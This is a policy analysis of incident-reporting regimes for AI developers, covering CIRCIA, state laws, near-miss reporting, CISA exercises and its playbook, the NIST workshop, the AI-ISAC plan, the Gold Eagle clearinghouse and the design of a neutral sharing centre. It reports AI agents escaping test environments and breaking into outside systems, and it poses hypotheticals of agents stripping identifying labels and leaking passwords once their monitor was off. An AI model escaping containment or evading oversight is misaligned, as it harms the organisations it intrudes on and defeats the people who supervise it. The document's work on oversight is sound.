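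### CIRCIA and AI developers

CIRCIA, the federal law on incident reporting by critical infrastructure, may eventually apply to AI developers too. It will require companies to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and that rule was still awaiting White House review in 2026.

CISA's 2024 draft rule would cover companies in 16 critical infrastructure sectors if they exceed the size limit for small businesses or meet other criteria for their sector. AI isn't a sector of its own, but information technology is, so the rule would probably cover the leading developers.

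The CIRCIA draft covers attacks that a company suffers, which is almost the reverse of the state laws. A developer whose weights were stolen would probably have to report the theft, even if no one was hurt. If a developer's AI agent broke into a power company, the power company would have to report, though it might not know that the intruder was an AI agent. The developer might also have to report if the agent had first broken through the developer's own internal systems, but its lawyers could argue that a test it had set up wasn't an attack on it. CIRCIA would therefore help with model theft, but would leave most control incidents for someone other than the developer to report.

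### Should the law require reports of near-misses?

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that reporting laws cover near-misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and a developer's internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and a trial of safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports. The Frontier Model Forum would leave near-misses to voluntary channels because it fears that a broad reporting duty would reduce candour and make important reports harder to notice.

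Voluntary reporting has a mixed record. NASA's aviation system, which gives pilots some protection if they file, receives many reports, while CISA's voluntary system offered much less protection and received very few. Voluntary sharing among AI developers may be working well inside the Forum, but outsiders can't check. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how members were using their agreement.

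The Frontier Model Forum now lists nine ways members may use the information they receive, all for safety or security, such as improving safeguards or training a model to close a known safety gap. This list should make members more willing to share, and it is more precise than the state laws, which let officials pass reports to other agencies without limiting what those agencies do with them. But passing a warning to a government isn't among the nine uses, so a near-miss reported only to the Forum may never reach an official.

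Denmark is a better test of whether compulsory reporting makes people less candid. Air traffic controllers there used to risk punishment if they reported letting two aircraft get too close, and they filed about 15 reports a year. In 2001 a new law made reporting compulsory and penalised failure to report, but promised confidentiality and immunity to those who reported. According to the air traffic service, controllers filed almost 1,000 reports in the first year.

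People can evidently report candidly under a legal duty. But the duty and the protection were introduced together, so nobody can say how much each contributed, and unlike air traffic controllers, companies have shareholders and competitors. The Forum's fear is most plausible where the law imposes a duty to report without protection, as it now does in California and New York. Both states exempt reports from public-records law, which keeps them from journalists and rivals, but neither state's reporting law stops a regulator or a plaintiff from using them.

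GovAI's safe harbour makes most sense for near-misses, because the main objection to a safe harbour is that it may deprive victims of evidence, and a near-miss has no victims. At little risk, a state could run a two-year trial in which it promised not to use near-miss reports against the companies that filed them, and see whether those reports were more frank than reports of actual incidents.

The Forum is also right to worry about volume, as the PHP security team's experience with invalid reports showed. If five developers each blocked 20 attempted escapes a week and reported every one, officials would receive 5,200 reports a year and would soon stop reading them carefully. That total is more than five times the maximum projected for the 15 staff in the 2024 proposal for a federal coordinator.

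But this is an argument against reporting every near-miss individually. The five developers could each send a monthly table of blocked attempts, sorted by cause, which would produce only 60 documents a year. They would write a full report only if just one safeguard had kept an agent from reaching an outside system or a thief from taking the weights. Developers would need a shared way of classifying events, which they don't yet have. Some would be tempted to put serious cases in the table, but an auditor could check a sample.

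Academic work on other industries also points towards a mix of compulsory and voluntary reporting. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend combining the two with public reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, counts near-misses as incidents and considers roles for both compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels. Neither paper could draw on a reporting system for advanced AI developers that had a track record.

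The events of 2026 support GovAI on the main point. According to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, two months before it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Kyla Guru, an Anthropic manager, told California legislators that OpenAI's incident had prompted the search in which Anthropic found its own models' first three break-ins (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). A warning in May might have started that search two months earlier. Any of the companies involved could have voluntarily sent or requested such a warning, but as far as anyone outside them knows, none did.

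### Independent investigations

GovAI argues for compulsory investigations largely because of what the voluntary ones left out. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13. At OpenAI's request, the researchers agreed not to investigate how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had responded. They learned a good deal about how the agents behaved, but other developers couldn't learn from the report why nobody at OpenAI had stopped the agents in time.

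An investigator with legal powers could choose its own questions, but it would make developers more nervous about what their staff say, so the rules on evidence would matter. American aviation has a useful compromise. When the National Transportation Safety Board investigates a crash, plaintiffs suing for damages can use the facts its staff collect, but not the board's conclusions about the cause.

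GovAI also recommends requiring developers to preserve specified data and making it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it. Both measures would help any investigator. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. If the agents' traffic had carried a reliable label identifying their operator, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI the same day. The developer's systems would have to attach the label somewhere the agent couldn't reach, because an agent trying to hide would have reason to remove it.

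### Open models and smaller agents

Reporting laws based on computing power miss dangerous models trained with little of it. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that the law should instead consider how autonomous a system is, where people use it and which tools it can control. It also calls for reports from the whole supply chain, because a developer that has published its weights can't see what happens to the copies.

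When Ukraine's national CERT found malware that used an open-weight Alibaba model to generate its commands, only a victim or Hugging Face, which hosted the model, could have filed a useful report.

Hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026, many presumably made by individuals or tiny companies. A law that required all of their makers to report would be expensive and widely ignored. It would be more practical to require reports from the few large hosts and cloud providers, and let everyone else report voluntarily through a simple form. The California and New York laws already require a way for the public to report, although officials don't have to review those reports.

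The laws don't exempt large open-weight models, so a developer that trains one above the threshold has the same duty as any other. New York's law applies to models operating even partly in the state, so in principle it could apply to a Chinese developer whose model runs on a server in Manhattan, though collecting the fine would be much harder. Such a developer would be a poor source of incident reports, but it could still receive warnings and pass on what its own testers find.

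### Several reports about one event

Suppose that in early 2027 an escaped agent disables a hospital's network in Dublin, and a patient dies. The developer is a listed American company whose model is available in New York. It could owe all of these notices:

| Recipient | When the clock starts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Police or another suitable authority, under both state laws | The developer discovers an imminent risk to other patients | 24 hours |
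| EU AI Office, under the code | The developer learns that its model was involved | 10 days for a death, or 2 if the disruption counts as serious and irreversible |
| New York | The developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | The developer decides that it has had a cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Four business days |
| California | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days |

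The White House also wants to be told "immediately". The hospital has its own duties under EU cybersecurity and privacy law and would need facts from the developer to meet them. If each of the developer's five notices took an engineer and a lawyer half a day, both would lose two and a half days, mostly in the week when the engineer was needed to contain the agent. The notices could also contradict one another, because the company would know more by the time it wrote the later ones.

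California and New York could already share a reporting form, because both laws require the same four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A report under the EU's code covers much more, including the chain of events and the root cause, but a developer can supply those later. A sensible common form would have one page of basic facts for all the authorities and a separate supplement for each.

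California and New York can also each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own, and developers can then choose to follow that instead. Developers that do so must send New York a copy of the federal report when they send it to the federal government, but California doesn't require a copy. New York's rule is better because a state needs to know about an incident to respond to it.

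The reporting process that Emil Michael is designing at the Department of War could serve this purpose without a new act of Congress, because guidance documents qualify. It would need a definition and a deadline, which the White House's October demand lacked. For a developer that opted in, the voluntary federal guidance would become binding, because failing to follow it would violate state law. Some companies might prefer to file the two short state forms because that would be less trouble.

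CIRCIA takes a similar approach among federal agencies. A company that has already sent substantially similar information to another agency within a similar timeframe won't have to report again to CISA, provided that agency and CISA have an agreement to share it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under several cybersecurity and privacy laws, but the proposal didn't include incident reports under the AI Act.

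A single form will be worse than separate forms if it combines the shortest deadline with the longest list of questions, because the developer will have to guess at the cause within a day or two. It also sends everything to the most feared recipient. An engineer who would happily tell an emergency office about a weakness may be much more guarded if the same page goes to a securities regulator, so the shared page should contain only what every recipient needs.

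## Exercises, workshops and plans for an AI sharing centre

Rehearsals are one way to find out how well officials will handle an incident report before a real one arrives. US agencies have held a few for AI and have also planned permanent bodies to receive and share information about incidents.

### CISA's two AI exercises

CISA held the federal government's first AI tabletop exercise in June 2024. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through their response to an invented emergency without touching real systems. More than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia discussing a cyber incident that involved an AI system. That September, Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data, hosted a second exercise in San Francisco about an incident in financial services. According to CISA, about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises.

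An exercise like this is a good way to find missing contacts and unclear roles before a real incident. If the facilitator announces that a bank's AI system is leaking customer records and asks who will call CISA, three people may answer at once, or nobody may. An engineer may offer to send the logs and then learn that the company's lawyers must approve this first.

Exercises show much less about candour. The organisers write the embarrassing facts into the scenario, so participants don't have to decide whether to admit that their team ignored a warning last month. No plaintiff or rival will use what they say against them, and people tend to behave well in front of 50 colleagues. Prompt reporting by every company in an exercise is therefore weak evidence that any of them would report promptly when a real report could drive customers away.

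The contacts people make at exercises also go out of date. CISA lost about a third of its workforce in 2025. If a developer had met three CISA officials and each had a one-in-three chance of leaving that year, there was about a 70% chance that at least one of them left.

CISA's announcement of the results gives no response times, mistakes or disagreements from either exercise, so outsiders can't tell how well the participants did. Lucas, a participant who published some impressions in *Thoughts*, was sceptical that AI needs its own arrangements, because it is a technique that people use in many fields, and fields such as finance and healthcare already have sharing structures that can adapt. This argument is persuasive for an attack on a bank's AI system, which the bank would report much as it reports other attacks, but less so for an agent that escapes from a developer's test environment,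 because no older field has a structure for that.

RAND, a research organisation, has run exercises about a much larger emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a series based on a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". Participants gave priority to rapid analysis of AI and cyber evidence, tougher infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. These are the opinions of people who had just struggled with an invented crisis, but the control incidents of 2026 support their view that a plan is needed.

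Organisers could learn more from unannounced exercises. They could ring each developer's emergency number at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and time how long it takes to reach someone who can shut down an agent. To test candour, a developer's board could let an outside auditor plant harmless traces of an escaped agent in the company's logs, and tell only the coordinator. Staff who found the traces would think the incident was real, and the auditor could see how much of what they found reached the coordinator and how much the company's lawyers removed. Staff might resent the trick, and a real incident could happen at the same time, so a developer could do this only rarely.

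### The playbook

The exercises contributed to the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which CISA published on January 14, 2025. It is for companies that develop, supply or use AI, and it explains how they can share information with CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. A report follows roughly this path:

1. The company decides to share something. This can be routine information about threats or a report on a particular incident or software flaw. The playbook has checklists of what to include, and CyberScoop notes that it also gives instructions for reporting newly found flaws.
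2. The company marks the report with a Traffic Light Protocol colour and sends it to CISA.
3. CISA's staff check the report and compare it with what they already know.
4. CISA decides what to do. It may warn organisations at risk, bring in other agencies or coordinate a joint response.
5. CISA passes the information on as widely as the colour allows, for example in a private alert to partners or a public advisory.

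The path is sensible, and a company that reads the playbook in advance will waste less time in an emergency. But the playbook describes what CISA *may* do after receiving a report and doesn't commit the agency to any deadlines, so a developer could follow every instruction and hear nothing for a week. It would be more useful if CISA promised to acknowledge an urgent report within, say, an hour and to name the official handling it.

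The playbook's scope is also narrow. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the subject as "AI-related cybersecurity information". The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident as one that threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of another system that it enables or creates, or of the information they hold. Theft of a model's weights clearly meets this definition, but a finding that a model can design pathogens does not. An agent breaking into another company's server fits awkwardly, because that server is neither an AI system nor something an AI system enables or creates. Developers could still report such cases, since the process is voluntary, but the checklists weren't designed for them.

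CISA published endorsements of the playbook from five companies. Four of them, Cisco, HiddenLayer, Palo Alto Networks and Protect AI, sell security or networking products, and only Stability AI trains general-purpose models. The leading developers may have liked the playbook too, but most of the endorsements come from companies that would report on attackers rather than on their own misbehaving models.

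### The NIST workshop

NIST held a public workshop on this wider range of incidents on May 14, 2026, with more than 400 participants. NIST's slides, *AI Incident Management*, set out two planned lines of work. The first would update existing guidance on cybersecurity incidents to cover attacks on AI systems. The second would produce recommendations for responding to AI misuse and malfunctions, particularly those that harm national security or public safety. NIST has decades of its own guidance to build on for the first but much less for the second.

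In November NIST published a report on the workshop, IR 8621. The NIST bulletin announcing it lists these areas for future work:

- updating the agency's general guidelines on computer incidents
- resources to help developers prepare for incidents
- monitoring AI systems and collecting evidence
- sharing information about incidents
- clarifying who is responsible for what among developers, users and "deployers", the companies that put a model to work in their own products.

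The last of these is easy to underestimate. Suppose a bank builds a customer service agent on a developer's model, and the agent sends one customer's records to another. The bank knows whom to contact, and the developer can tell whether the same fault affects other banks. Each has only half the information an adequate report needs, and each may expect the other to send the report.

People who attend a workshop on incident management are likely to think it needs more work, so the length of the list is not surprising. The timing makes the findings more credible, because the participants met two months before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations, and the events that followed exposed gaps in monitoring and sharing. But NIST published the report almost six months after the workshop, so hindsight may have influenced which points it emphasised.

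By then, NIST, NSA and CISA had partly filled the second gap with their October practices for developers. The list of responsibilities to clarify doesn't mention government, at least in the bulletin's version. This is a serious omission for anyone designing a channel, because a developer can't rehearse calling an agency that hasn't decided who will take the call.

### The plan for an AI-ISAC

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told DHS to work with CAISI and the White House cyber office to set up a permanent information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. The centre would share information on threats to AI security across all critical infrastructure sectors. Cybersecurity Dive points out that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than for a sector such as banking or water.

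When Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, gave an update on February 3, 2026, a draft memo with "a couple of different options" was circulating among the agencies and there was no timeline. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, Andersen thought the most important question was how to balance government and industry leadership. So seven months after the plan, officials still hadn't settled who would run the centre. There has been no public sign since then that it has opened.

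Andersen said the delay was because the government wanted to get the design right, so that industry wouldn't later feel the need to create a parallel group. But industry already had one, as the members of the Frontier Model Forum had signed their sharing agreement in March 2025, four months before the Action Plan. Andersen also said that officials didn't want to duplicate what private companies were doing, which suggests that they knew about the problem. An AI-ISAC could still add a good deal to the Forum's agreement by bringing in agencies, infrastructure companies and smaller developers.

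### Gold Eagle

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a different body and didn't mention the AI-ISAC. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteered. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws so that people didn't scan the same code twice, check that the flaws were real, and help release the most urgent fixes first.

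The clearinghouse opened on July 14, twelve days late, under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun to receive and rank flaws. Its intake system comes from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, the home of the first CERT, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

| | AI-ISAC | Gold Eagle | Frontier Model Forum agreement |
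|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Undecided in February 2026. DHS leads the planning | The Treasury, with CISA and the Department of War | The member companies |
| Who pays | Not announced | Agencies, from existing resources | The member companies |
| Who can join | Probably AI companies and infrastructure operators | AI developers, infrastructure operators and open-source projects | Member developers only |
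| What it carries | Threats to AI security | Software flaws | Flaws, threats and worrying capabilities |
| Latest position | No public launch | Open since July 2026 | In use since March 2025 |

CyberScoop reports that the Treasury manages Gold Eagle, but SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) says that at launch the administration hadn't named the agency that would oversee daily operations. It also hadn't explained how it would protect the data or how the programme would work with CISA's existing ones. Data protection is especially important here because a list of unrepaired flaws in hospitals and power companies would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

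Officials also haven't named the members. SC Media expected Anthropic to take part. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the national cyber director as saying that developers of open-source AI models are included. If this is right, Gold Eagle already includes some companies that the Frontier Model Forum doesn't.

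Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises for the programme were overblown, but that it could help organisations decide what to fix first. The PHP emergency of October 2026 would make a good test. A reviewer could ask when Gold Eagle learned of the flaws, whom it told, and whether anybody installed the fix sooner as a result.

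Even if Gold Eagle works perfectly, it covers only part of what an AI channel needs to handle. It can receive a report that a model found a security flaw in a web browser, but the order doesn't cover stolen model weights, escaped agents or pathogen design. The order is also subject to available appropriations and provides no new money, so the Treasury and its partners have to staff Gold Eagle with people who already have other work.

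Responsibility has since spread further. The task force that demanded incident reports in October was supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, but Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) found no sign of CISA in it. In November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). After a single incident, a developer could now reasonably send a software flaw to the Treasury, a stolen password to CISA and an account of its escaped agent to the Department of War.

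### The case against a central clearinghouse

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, thinks a federal clearinghouse is a mistake and cites the decline of Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) after 2020 as evidence. The group argues that companies stay away because government clearinghouses don't give them timely information they can use. It dismisses fear of antitrust law as a myth.

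It also objects to giving the state more control over AI. The group believes the order's system of early government access to models slows down defenders, encourages groupthink and lets well-connected companies influence who gets a model first.

The group would prefer AI developers to give their best models directly to the people who maintain software. Anthropic did this in Project Glasswing, which let selected companies use its Mythos model on their own code. The companies found thousands of flaws and could repair them without waiting for an agency. A company that runs a network has a strong interest in protecting it and knows which repairs would break something else. This is a good argument, and it applies to a large share of the flaws that AI models find.

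The record of AIS is weaker evidence against Gold Eagle than the group suggests, because AIS is an automated feed that CISA stopped promoting, while Gold Eagle is an office where a person reads a report and calls the right company. The clearinghouse is also separate from the arrangement for early access to models, which the order covers in a different section. Gold Eagle has no power to approve releases or make anyone fix a flaw. But the export controls that came ten days after the order make the group's worry about state control hard to dismiss. They are also a good reason to keep the office that receives reports separate from the officials who decide whether a model may be sold.

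The best reply is that sometimes nobody who knows about a danger can fix it. A software company will repair its own product once it has the details, but no company is responsible for solving the problem when a model can design a virus, and the people at risk from stolen weights don't run the network the thief broke into. These cases need somebody who can contact police, laboratories and hospitals that none of the developers deal with. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for such a body, an "AI threat fusion center", in which a central team would combine what different organisations know.

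Coordination can help even with ordinary flaws. In August 2026, three organisations reported the same PHP problem. Independent discoveries are a useful warning that attackers may find the flaw too, but a small team of volunteers shouldn't have to work out that three long reports describe one problem. Project Glasswing isn't fully decentralised either, since Anthropic chose who could take part. The Internet Governance Project accepts that Glasswing needs better governance.

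### Who should run it?

There is wide agreement that AI needs better information sharing, but much less about who should run it. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among ways to improve AI security. They ranked it sixth for cost-effectiveness, while frameworks and playbooks for incident response came third. Some of the agenda's authors work for companies that could profit from its advice, but their disclosure statement doesn't list sharing among the recommendations that would benefit them directly. The rankings are opinions, but they support writing the playbooks before an ideal institution exists.

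The sharing centre could take three forms. Developers could run it themselves, as they do the Frontier Model Forum. An office inside a government agency could act as coordinator, as researchers proposed in 2024. Or a neutral third party could run it, one that neither competes with developers nor regulates them.

| | Run by developers | Government coordinator | Neutral third party |
|---|---|---|---|
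| Speed | Fast among members, slower to anyone else | Fast with enough staff, slow if secrecy rules apply | One extra step before officials can act |
| Candour | Good about attackers, worse about members' own mistakes | Poor if reports can lead to punishment | Probably the best |
| Reach | Members and their contacts | Widest within the country | Wide, but only with other people's cooperation |
| Accountability | Weak | Strong if auditors and Congress can see its work | Depends on its contract |

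In an invented case that illustrates the differences, a developer finds on a Friday night that an agent under test has posted working passwords for 40 companies on a public website. A manager had switched off the agent's monitor that afternoon to make the test run faster.

A centre run by the rival developers themselves would be the quickest way to alert them, because one engineer can tell four others within minutes to check whether their agents use the same tool. Warning the 40 companies would take one person ten hours if each call lasts 15 minutes, and some of the people who answer will suspect a fraud. A government coordinator could call with more authority and could ask its counterparts abroad to warn the foreign companies, but it can do this on a Friday night only if somebody is at work. Keeping one desk open all week takes about five people, allowing for leave and training, so two desks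 would use ten of the 15 staff in the 2024 proposal. A third party would need the same number of staff, and it would also have to bring in the police if the passwords were already in use.

Other developers would learn the most from the fact that the monitor was switched off. The company would be least willing to reveal this, both to rivals who want its customers and to an agency that could investigate it or cancel a contract. A third party could promise to pass on the lesson without naming the company, but there are so few developers that the others might guess which one it was. The best evidence for this design is NASA's aviation reporting system, though its success is partly due to the regulator's promise of leniency.

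The law slightly favours a private recipient as well. Under the 2015 Act, a company that sends a cyber threat indicator to another private organisation is protected from lawsuits without going through CISA. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to a private organisation's files, although it applies to whatever the organisation forwards to an agency. Neither advantage would protect the admission about the monitor from a court order.

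The 2024 proposal compares its coordinator with an ISAC, which mainly serves its members, who use its warnings to protect themselves. The coordinator would send warnings to whoever could reduce the danger, including companies that had never heard of it. The Frontier Model Forum defines information sharing broadly enough to include governments and civil society, but its agreement binds only its members. A government office can add secret intelligence, which a third party could receive only if its staff had security clearances. A third party has an advantage abroad, because a French or Chinese developer might talk to an independent institute but not to the Department of War.

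Accountability is the weakest point of a centre that developers run, because the companies that have the incidents would also decide what the public learned about them. GAO and the inspectors general can examine a government office, and their audits revealed most of what the public knows about the failures of AIS. Such audits work only if the office keeps records and lets auditors see them, and the administration's secrecy about its testing framework gives some reason to doubt that it would. A third party would answer to whoever wrote its contract. The contract could require it to publish the number of urgent reports, how long each took to reach somebody who could act, and how often it decided not to pass one on.

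A neutral third party therefore looks like the best first recipient for reports of escaped agents and near-misses, because much of their value lies in admissions that developers would hide from a regulator or a rival. Reports of stolen weights should go to the FBI first, since it can get a hosting company to preserve evidence. Developers needn't remember two phone numbers in an emergency if the third party's duty officer can bring an FBI agent into the same call. The 2024 proposal also allowed for a mixture, with its coordinator as a minimum and other reporting routes continuing alongside it.

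The Software Engineering Institute is an obvious candidate for the neutral role, since it has handled sensitive reports about software for decades and built Gold Eagle's intake system. The Department of War sponsors the institute, so it isn't completely neutral, and it would have to hire people who understand how AI agents misbehave. A new non-profit could be more independent but would start without contacts, cleared staff or anyone's trust.

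Funding could also undermine a third party's independence. The 2024 proposal's $8 million a year would come to $1.6 million each for five developers. They could easily afford this, but if the centre had to request the money every year, a developer that disliked one of its warnings could threaten to stop paying. To reduce this risk, the government could pay half, and the developers could put five years of their share into an account that none of them could withdraw from.
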